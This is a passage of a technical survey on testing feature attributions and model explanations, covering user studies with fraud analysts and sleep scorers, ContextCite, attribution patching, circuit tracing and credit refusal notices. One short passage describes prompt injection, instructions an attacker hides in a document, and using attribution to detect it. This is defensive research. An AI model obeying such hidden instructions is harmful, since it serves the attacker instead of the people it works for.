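*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations in real fraud review. Three professional analysts reviewed payments that an online shop's fraud model was unsure about. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally the data, the score and the six features with the largest attributions. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for decision trees. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

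Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later with the same analysts, who had not seen these transactions before. They used the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts refer doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy (2021) | Seconds per case (2021) | Accuracy (2022) | Seconds per case (2022) | Revenue lost (2022) |
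|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

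In the 2021 results, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. But the difference between the score alone and the score with explanations was not statistically significant, and analysts were most accurate without the model. Even the drop in accuracy from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because the researchers had chosen a threshold of 0.1.

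The 2022 experiment replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that the shop would lose to wrong decisions. By this measure, a missed fraud counted 3.75 times as much as a blocked legitimate purchase of the same value. The change matters because an analyst who approved every payment would have caught no fraud but still been right 85% of the time, which is better than any accuracy in the table.

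None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost. Analysts were significantly slower with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, and their decisions were about as good with fake explanations as with real ones. Explanations still made them more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They noticed that something was wrong with the fake explanations and rated the quality of the information much lower, but this did not measurably change their decisions.

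These results are stronger evidence against a large benefit for these analysts than against a small one. Each condition included only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the three real methods, a gap that could be due to chance. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results, because the analysts saw SHAP first and the fake explanations last, when they may have learned to ignore explanations. In interviews, the analysts said explanations helped them decide where to look, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

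### Sleep specialists and an AI assistant

Kraft and colleagues tested an AI system that marks arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. Eight professional scorers used two versions, one that only suggested events and one that also explained its suggestions. They used each version either from the start of scoring or to check a recording they had already marked by hand. The explanations included DeepLIFT attributions, the model's confidence at each moment and its decision threshold, so the study does not isolate the effect of the attributions.

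The researchers used two reference answers. One was the clinic's own annotations, the kind they had used to train the AI. The other was a consensus built from the unaided markings of the eight scorers and the clinic. The figures below are F1 scores, which combine the share of true events that someone finds with the share of their markings that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Reference answer | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI checking | AI alone |
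|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's annotations | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The AI brought the scorers significantly closer to the clinic's annotations, but no closer to the consensus. With its help, the share of consensus events they found rose from 69% to 84%, while the share of their markings that matched the consensus fell from 51% to 44%. They added many of the AI's suggestions and rarely deleted anything. A clinic that wants all its staff to follow one standard could count this as a success, but it is not evidence that the scorers became more accurate in general.

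The main result in favour of giving reasons is an improvement of about 30% when the AI checked finished work. Kraft and colleagues based this figure on the scorers' F1 divided by the AI's F1 on the same recording, which was about 0.90 with reasons (0.59/0.66) and about 0.69 without (0.52/0.75). The scorers' F1 was only about 13% higher with reasons, and the rest of the improvement came from the AI doing worse on the recording that scorers checked with reasons. Each condition used a different patient's recording, so the patient could also account for some or all of the 13%. When the AI helped from the start, scorers did slightly worse with reasons (0.54) than without (0.58).

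Kraft and colleagues warn that a high ratio shows closeness to the AI's suggestions but does not guarantee accuracy. They also compared the total number of arousals, which matters more for diagnosis. Giving reasons had no significant effect on this total. Counts were closer to the clinic's when the AI checked finished work than when it helped from the start, though this may be partly because the recordings were different.

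The scorers' opinions were much clearer than their results. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated the version with reasons higher than the version without for usefulness (9.0 against 7.4), trust (8.8 against 7.3) and enjoyment (9.0 against 7.0). Seven of the eight would use the system as it was or with small changes. But adding reasons roughly doubled the median time, from 18 to 36 minutes when the AI helped from the start and from 38 to 66 minutes when it checked finished work. The instructions required scorers to engage with the explanations, so the extra time might shrink with practice.

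All eight scorers found the explanations completely understandable, and they rated their plausibility at 8.5. Yet the attributions gave the most weight to breathing and pulse, whereas professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain recording. The researchers also used random noise as the baseline for DeepLIFT, and acknowledged that this could produce artefacts in some signals. A high plausibility rating doesn't show whether the AI really relies on breathing and pulse or the attributions are misleading.

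Some scorers did learn from the AI. One said it had correctly detected leg movements that the scorer had missed. Another trusted it too much, saying it had marked 95% of arousals correctly. Judged against the consensus, this person's markings after the AI's check included 75 correct events and 236 false ones. In one session, the same scorer looked only at the AI's suggestions and finished in five minutes. This gave the best count of the eight because the AI did well on that recording, but a scorer who works this way would miss every event that the AI misses.

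### Whether attributions improve decisions

Results from other experiments are mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites several in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions.

Some of the positive results concern particular groups of people. Kraft and colleagues cite Gaube et al. (2023), in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. They also cite Prinster et al. (2024), in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of individual images than with general explanations based on typical examples. In Wang and Yin's (2022) study of reoffending, feature attributions helped people with some knowledge of the subject understand the model and judge when to trust it. *Exploring the Impact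 of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which describes that study, also reports a less favourable one by Chen et al. (2023), in which feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance when an AI's income predictions were wrong. But in a stock trading experiment by Cau et al. (2023), people relied more on a confident but mistaken AI when its explanations were based on examples than when they were based on features.

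Some positive results also lack the right comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an early study in which five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen with an AI and SHAP than on their own. Nobody saw the AI's predictions without SHAP, so the predictions alone may have produced the whole benefit.

Accuracy can also rise while over-reliance gets worse. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and officers follow its advice 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They get 64 of the 80 right and catch 4 of the AI's 20 errors, for a total of 68 correct decisions. If seeing attributions leads them to follow the advice 95% of the time, they get 76 right and catch only 1 error, for a total of 77. Accuracy has risen by 9 points, but the officers catch fewer mistakes, and the AI alone would have scored 80. Researchers should therefore report results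 separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

Interface design can reduce overreliance on AI. Kraft and colleagues cite Buçinca et al. (2021), who found that people often deferred to an AI's mistaken suggestions unless the interface prompted them to think the case through.

### A review procedure

A lender that wants its credit officers to review attributions can avoid most of these failures with five steps:

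1. **Decide what would change the model.** Write down the rule before anyone sees a score. For example, if two of three officers call a feature irrelevant, and altering it reverses more than 1% of decisions, the lender retrains without it. Otherwise people may notice a problem and do nothing about it, as the fraud analysts did with fake explanations.
2. **Draw cases at random.** Take them from the applications the model actually receives, at the real rate of default. Hand-picked cases can make almost any method look good, and the fraud experiments gave different results at fraud rates of 50% and 15%. If the lender adds extra cases where the model was wrong, it should report them separately.
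3. **Record expectations first.** Each officer sees the application and writes down which features should matter, and in which direction, before seeing the attribution. This makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards, as the data scientist did with the spike at age 38.
4. **Mix in false attributions.** Some can have their scores reversed and others can come from a different applicant. Officers should know that some lists are false but not which ones, and nobody should use the false lists for live decisions.
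5. **Use several reviewers and measure their agreement.** They should work separately, because one person's view may be unusual and a group discussion can hide that.

The false attributions let the lender estimate how likely an approved list is to be real. Suppose half of the lists are false, and officers approve 90% of the real ones and 80% of the false ones. An approved list then has a 53% chance of being real, barely above the 50% chance before review. If officers approve only 20% of the false ones, the chance rises to 82%. These figures apply only to the kinds of error that the lender planted, so the lender should plant subtle errors as well as obvious ones.

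The lender also has to check that the false lists are false. Moving debt to the top of the applicant's Shapley values may not make the list false, because debt is also the feature whose removal lowers the score most. Reversing the order, with short history first and missed payments last, is safer because it matches neither correct list.

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement between reviewers. In the 2021 fraud experiment, pairs of analysts who saw the risk score agreed on 63% of the payments they had in common. But they approved about 77% of payments, and two people who each approve 77% at random will agree 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

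κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Jesus and colleagues report a kappa of −0.02 when analysts saw the score alone and 0.53 when they also saw LIME explanations, though from a small set of shared payments. The analysts' accuracy did not improve significantly with LIME, so the higher kappa is not evidence that LIME helped them reach the right answers. They may have agreed more simply because LIME named the same feature in 90% of its explanations.

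When agreement among reviewers is low, practitioners should be wary of treating any one reviewer as the standard. In the sleep study, kappa among the nine sets of markings was 0.11, although every participant had at least four years of experience. If credit officers disagree this much, the lender should first check that they are answering the same question. Some may be ranking the reasons for a high score, while others rank the changes that would help the applicant most.

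## Checking attributions in language models

The tests used on loan models and image classifiers also work on language models, but the items to score may instead be passages of input text or components inside the network. The output is usually text, so the tester first has to turn it into a number, such as the probability that the model will write a particular sentence.

### Which passages led to a statement

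Suppose the lender uses a language model to summarise loan files. One file contains the sentence "no missed payments since 2019", but the model writes that the applicant has missed payments since 2019. A search for passages that support this statement would find nothing. Context attribution looks for the passages that caused the statement, so it should point to the "no missed payments" sentence.

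Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

1. Split the input text into sentences.
2. Delete a random set of sentences, and compute the probability p that the model would still write the same statement. Repeat this at least 32 times.
3. Convert each probability to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and fit a linear model that predicts it from which sentences were present. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero.
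4. Use the remaining weights as scores.

This method is close to LIME, but it doesn't give extra weight to variants near the original. It needs few runs because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the statement became. They used two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and three datasets of questions and news articles. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and removal of one sentence at a time. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one language model needs testing again on another.

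Repeated information can make a deletion test misleading. Suppose two documents in the loan file both report missed payments. The assistant mentions them with probability 0.9 if it has either document and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing either document alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so scoring documents by removing them one at a time gives both zero. A linear fit to the logits for all four combinations, without the penalty, gives each document about 2.2. Those scores look wrong if the test deletes only the top-ranked document, because the probability doesn't change. Deleting both lowers the logit by 4.4, the sum of their scores. Testers should therefore delete the top passages together as well as singly.

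ContextCite can also help find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the planted instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time. But every response has a highest-scoring sentence, even when the documents are clean, so someone still has to read that sentence to check whether it is an injection.

They also found that Llama-3-8B was better at judging its own answers when it saw only the top-ranked sentences instead of the whole text. Some of that gain may come from having less to read. Giving the model equally short extracts from an ordinary search would show how much the attribution adds.

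### Scoring the parts of a programming prompt

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FeatureSHAP, which uses only a model's output text rather than the probabilities that ContextCite needs. It therefore also works on commercial models whose internals are private. FeatureSHAP splits a prompt into meaningful parts, such as separate requirements, and reruns the model with different parts missing. The value function is the similarity between each new output and the original, and Shapley values divide the credit among the parts. One weakness is that two programs that do the same job in different ways can get a low similarity score.

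Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by inserting nonsense into prompts, such as a sentence about zebras navigating caves. They kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. Across four models and two tasks, FeatureSHAP gave the nonsense average scores of 0.010 to 0.049, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scoring.

However, a small positive score could be correct, rather than the expected score of zero. The filter shows that the sentence has no effect when the rest of the prompt is present, but Shapley values also cover prompts with other parts missing, where the same sentence might change the output.

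In a harder version, the planted sentence came from another programming prompt. Vitale and colleagues compared FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini, which guessed the scores from the prompt and output. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but GPT-5-mini gave the planted text a lower average score in three. GPT-5-mini never reran the model, so it probably picked out the sentence that didn't fit. Since guessing was nearly enough to pass, passing this test is weak evidence that a method's scores are faithful to the model.

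They then asked 37 people to judge six of FeatureSHAP's explanations. The paper calls them practitioners, but only seven worked in industry, and most of the others were graduate students from the researchers' own academic networks. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. To rate faithfulness, participants judged whether the most strongly highlighted parts mattered most to the output. They could answer only from their own expectations, so their ratings measured plausibility.

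No participants saw false or missing highlights for comparison, so the survey can't show whether the explanations improved decisions. One participant worried that highlights might lead a developer to accept code that handles the highlighted requirements well but ignores the others. Researchers could test this by planting faults in the code for requirements with low attribution scores.

### Patching internal components

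Researchers also want to know which parts of a network produce a behaviour. A part may be a single neuron or an attention head, which is a unit that moves information between words. The standard experiment is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They then rerun the first prompt with one component's activity copied from the second, and measure how the output changes:

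effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Here a is the component's activity on the first prompt, δ is the difference in its activity between the two prompts, and M is the output score, for instance the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The second prompt is the baseline, so changing it can change the attribution.

Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in one 70-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output:

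estimate = δ × ∂M/∂a

If a is a list of numbers, the program multiplies each change by its slope and adds the results. This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes.

The loan model shows how attribution patching can fail. If we treat debt as an internal component and the logistic probability of default as the output, setting debt to zero lowers this applicant's probability from 0.9994 to 0.9526, a drop of about 0.047. Attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.0025, about 19 times too small, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the starting point.

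Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of flatness, called saturation, makes attribution patching miss important components. The other main cause is cancellation. For example, a component might raise the output by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the slopes overstate the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

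The usual remedy is to run real patching on the components with the largest estimates. This removes false alarms, but it cannot find a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components, which statistically limits how large a missed effect is likely to be. They reduce the two errors in the estimates themselves by recalculating the attention step exactly and by averaging estimates that each leave out one layer's contribution.

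### How large the errors are

An early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), found only a weak relationship between estimated and real effects, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper took as a sign that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be. The slope is poor evidence of this, because an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and two sets of scores with that correlation and equal spread would have a slope of 0.52 anyway.

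Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in attribution patching's estimates on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, they divided the average error by the range of real effects. The result ran from 7% on a task about comparing numbers to 69% on one about recalling facts. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who checked only the estimate's top 20 would have missed it.

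They propose correcting the estimate for curvature:

corrected estimate = δ × ∂M/∂a + ½ δ² × ∂²M/∂a²

For large changes, they split δ into several steps and correct each one. On the loan example, the methods predict the following drops in probability when debt goes to zero.

| Method | Drop in probability |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0025 |
| With one curvature correction | 0.0081 |
| With five smaller steps, each corrected | 0.042 |
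| Real patching | 0.047 |

A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a warning that the estimate may be inaccurate. For debt, the ratio is about 2.2, well above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang flag a component. In their tests on one model, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

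The correction worked better on some tasks than on others. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on a task about tracking names, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall. Smaller steps may not be enough to fix the error on factual recall. On one smaller model, Integrated Gradients along the same path had almost the same error on that task as the five-step correction, about 41%. With enough steps, Integrated Gradients attributions must add up to the real effect, so either the ten steps used were too few or the error has another source.

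Another objection is that correcting the estimate for one attention head takes at least two backward passes, while patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Patching is therefore usually the better choice for anyone who already has a shortlist of heads. The curvature formula is more useful for understanding why an estimate fails.

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for components that nobody patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, point out that a large estimated effect does not imply a large error. They therefore use part of the available computing time to measure a representative sample of components, then add the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. On a 9-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing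 time to measure the components with the largest estimates. However, adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate leaves their signed order unchanged, so an overlooked component would not rise above other unmeasured ones.

Even exact patching tests one component at a time. If two attention heads do the same job, patching only one may not change the output because the other still does that job. The researcher has to patch both at once to see their effect.

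### Attribution graphs

A list of important components does not show how they work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a prompt to one output word. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, build a graph as follows:

1. Train a replacement model, in which up to 30 million simpler units stand in for the original's neurons. These units are also called features, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
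2. Run the prompt with the original's attention patterns held fixed, and add error terms so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly.
3. Compute each active feature's direct effect on later ones, as its activity times the weight of the connection.
4. Drop the features and connections that matter little, and group similar features by hand.

Because of the error terms, matching outputs are not evidence that the two models work the same way. Without those terms, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The sample was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

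Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They say the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

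In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, it appeared to identify Texas first and then combine "Texas" with "capital" to get Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because random damage to the network would be unlikely to produce that city.

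Other interventions are less convincing. Some test direct effects in the early layers, which must agree with the graph because the technique holds those layers at values set by the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

Tests of the output can also give mixed results. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is better evidence for separate paths than for a detailed account of the arithmetic.

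Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly and found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. A long chain of steps in a graph is therefore less reliable than a single connection.

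Later work has extended the method and made it easier to check. The original graphs show what information attention moves between words, but not why it moves that information. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of the attention patterns. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for models whose weights anyone can download. With the software package, *circuit-tracer*, outsiders can draw the graphs and run the interventions, setting features to chosen values and observing the output. Researchers from several organisations have since collaborated on replications and extensions, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss.

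### The model's own explanation

A language model can also explain its answer in words. Such explanations are the easiest to obtain, but they need as much testing as the others. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners about evaluating these explanations. All nine said automated scoring was becoming popular. The five from industry said it was almost always the default for judging free text, because people did not have time to read every example. Several did not know how far to trust the scores, and one said the system should explain how it arrived at them.

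The researchers then built a tool for checking written explanations of answers about images. It shows three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Visual fidelity** is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms.
- **Contrastiveness** is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer, divided by its total support for all the possible answers.
- **Concept attribution** is the share of relevant objects in the image that the explanation mentions.

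One question was about the relationship between a cow and a sheep. The model answered that it was symbiotic, but the correct answer was competitive. The explanation got a perfect 1 for concept attribution because it mentioned both animals, so that score alone didn't reveal the problem. Its contrastiveness was only 0.479 (0.915/(0.915 + 0.995)), because it supported the wrong answer (0.915) slightly less than the right one (0.995).

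In a trial with 16 people, mostly doctoral students, participants flagged an average of 2.4 possible problems in ten minutes with the tool and 1.7 with a spreadsheet-style display of the same information. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Hossain and colleagues did not check whether the flagged problems were real. The tool may have helped people find more faults or made them more likely to suspect faults.

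None of the three scores measures faithfulness. In this study, the model wrote its explanation after choosing its answer, so the explanation could not have caused the answer, although it might still describe the cause correctly. An explanation can score high on all three by giving a good argument that had nothing to do with the model's choice.

Practitioners can check whether a language model's explanation is faithful by changing the input it cites and running the model again. Suppose a model refuses a loan applicant and gives missed payments as the reason. The lender can remove the missed payments from the file and compare the probability of refusal before and after. If the probability hardly changes, the explanation is doubtful, though the missed payments may still have contributed if something else in the file was enough for a refusal by itself.

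Comparing probabilities is better than comparing decisions, because removing a fact can change the probability a lot without changing the decision, as removing missed payments did in the original loan model. The lender should also change facts that the explanation leaves out, such as the applicant's name. If that changes the probability of refusal, the explanation has omitted a fact that affects the model's output.

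### Combining internal and behavioural tests

Behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone thinks to try, and internal methods cover only the mechanisms they can represent, so results from one can help practitioners decide where to use the other. For example, if Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the one, the separate paths in the attribution graph would be a reason to doubt that explanation.

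Suppose an analyst at the lender finds an internal feature that responds to foreign names, and changing this feature alters the probability of refusal in five loan files. This shows the feature can affect decisions, but five files are too few to show how often it does. The lender can change only the names in 1,000 real applications and compare the decisions. If they change, the lender has a problem to fix, even if the analyst has misunderstood the feature.

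If changing the names does not change the decisions, the feature may still matter in unusual files outside the sample. The analyst can then search a larger collection for the files where the feature is most active and repeat the name change there. If decisions depend on names but no internal feature seems to explain why, the behavioural result should take precedence, because the internal method may have missed the cause.

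## Use in deployed systems

Companies that build attributions into working products have mostly used one method at a time and relied on experts to judge the results. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, so the findings about deployment come from the other thirty or so. Even in that group, about a third came from universities, think tanks and other non-profits.

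Engineers were the most common users of explanations, and they used them mainly to debug models before launch. The people affected by a model's decisions rarely saw the explanations. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Most organisations implicitly treated the judgement of domain experts as the ground truth.

Bhatt and colleagues also list eight deployments and the criterion each used to evaluate its explanations. Three of them, including a loan repayment model, used completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output. Exact Shapley values always pass this check, so it can catch a software error but not a bad choice of baseline. In the loan example, the scores (3, 2.5, 2) and (3, 0, 4) both pass, each against its own baseline. Only one of the eight, a smile detector, used a measure of faithfulness.

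### Three early workflows

One firm helped banks explain their credit models. Data scientists first trained a model to the accuracy they wanted, and risk analysts stress-tested it. Decision-makers then vetted the outputs and decided whether to override them. Next, the firm computed Shapley values, which the analysts reviewed before launch to check that the model used the same features a person would.

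The stress tests and the review complement each other, since a model can use sensible features and still fail in a recession. But the firm also preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. Matching intuition shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

The banks' support staff could also turn the scores into percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". For the loan applicant, missed payments would account for 40% (3 of 7.5 points). A customer could easily take this to mean that missed payments caused the refusal, even though the lender would have refused the applicant without them.

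A second firm analysed video of drivers' faces. Its engineers used heatmaps to see why a smile detector had made a mistake, and this worked well for single videos. It did not scale to 100 million frames, because the same pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next, which makes its average score meaningless. In tabular data, by contrast, a column such as debt has the same meaning for every applicant. The firm considered clustering the heatmaps, but people would still have had to label each cluster.

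A possible solution is to locate the mouth, eyes and cheeks in every frame, add up the scores within each region and average those totals across frames. The firm's detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people's cheeks rise when they smile, and regional totals could have shown how often it did so. To detect drowsiness, the firm instead trained separate models for signs that experts consider important, such as closed eyes and yawns, and fed their outputs into a simple final model.

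In the third case, an insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. It used influence functions, but the calculation was too slow to offer to customers. When the insurer ran it anyway, many of the influential records were outliers that mattered for every driver. These results may have been correct, since an unusual record can shift a whole model, but the insurer needed a similarity search to find customers who resemble a given driver.

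### How a refusal becomes a list of reasons

In the United States, Regulation B gives lenders 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of a decision. A refused applicant must receive the specific reasons or be told of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, with these main points:

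- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The notice need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

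Under the interpretation, a lender may choose as its reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below applicants as a whole. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

These comparisons are easy with a traditional scorecard, which gives separate points for each factor. In the loan model, 4 points depend on both debt and short history, so the two factors don't have separate points. A lender with such a model needs an attribution to divide the shared points, such as the Shapley values proposed in Wells Fargo's *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022).

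The choice of reference can change the reasons completely. Suppose each feature in the loan model is either 0 or 1, and the lender refuses anyone with a score of 4 or more. The refused applicant, who scores 7.5, then gets these Shapley values:

| Reference | Reference's score | Missed payments | Debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing adverse | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Missed payments and debt | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
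| Missed payments and short history | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Missed payments only | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| All eight kinds of applicant, equally common | 2.75 on average | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

Missed payments rank first when the applicant is compared with a spotless one. Their attribution is zero when the comparison is with any of the three kinds of applicant who only just pass, because all three have missed payments too. Weighting those three equally gives attributions of 0 for missed payments, 2.33 for debt and 2 for short history, so the notice would list debt and then short history. This notice is more useful because removing either factor would get the applicant approved, while removing missed payments would not.

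Shanklin and colleagues also favour a reference close to the passing score, and point out that the regulator's first example uses one. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

Even with a good reference, practitioners must still choose how to divide joint effects. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If credit use was misreported, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check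 it.

Ranking factors by the effect of removing them one at a time would fix this case, but it would give no credit to two factors that are each enough to trigger the same penalty. A lender could keep the Shapley ranking and add a check that flags any refusal in which removing one unlisted factor would reverse the decision.

### Two groups of people who just passed

Even "people who only just passed" can mean different comparison groups. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records from a known formula and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people just on the passing side of the cutoff. One policy drew the 50 at random, and the other chose those the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

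Switching between the two policies changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants, while replacing the trained model with the true formula changed it for only about 7%. The choice of reference therefore mattered much more than errors in the model. The effect on actual notices would probably be smaller, because a notice can list up to four reasons and the simulation had only six groups of features.

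The next table shows their most extreme example. This applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The last three rows are Shapley values in log odds of default.

| | Applicant | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Any account 30 or more days late | Yes | 54% | 100% |
| Score for late payments | – | 1.87 | 0.61 |
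| Score for revolving credit | – | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Score for age of credit file | – | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The random group used as much of their credit as the applicant, so revolving credit could not explain the gap. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, so late payments explained less of it. Both groups fit the regulator's description of people at or slightly above the passing score, so the lender has to choose one and record why.

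The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet file age counted against them in the random comparison. This follows from the simulated formula, in which heavy borrowing is less risky in a new file. The notice would list file age as the second reason, but the rules do not require it to say whether the file was too old or too new. A reader would almost certainly conclude that it was too new. A lender should therefore state the direction whenever it is the opposite of what people would expect.

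Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and credit use as one group, because changing one without the others would create an impossible record. But the group's score does not show which of the three to name on the notice.

### Checking the reasons before launch

Before a bank uses a model, validators who did not build it are supposed to challenge it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, lists interpretability measures and comparison with other models among the possible ways to assess whether a model's design is sound. The guidance does not name an attribution method or set a passing score.

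Independent tests of the available tools have been rare. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre in the United States, ran a large one with researchers from Stanford. It was first published in 2022 and expanded in July 2023. The researchers used several diagnostic tools to answer the same questions about the same lending models and checked whether the answers were consistent. They also judged fidelity and usability. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, which presents some of the results, lists seven financial technology companies and a set of open-source tools, including SHAP, as participants.

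A validator can do similar work on one lender's notices. Three checks follow from the credit examples:

1. Set the named factors to their reference values and rerun the model to see whether it now approves the applicant.
2. Recompute the reasons with a second acceptable reference group, and count how many notices change.
3. Compare the wording of the notice with the scores, including their signs.

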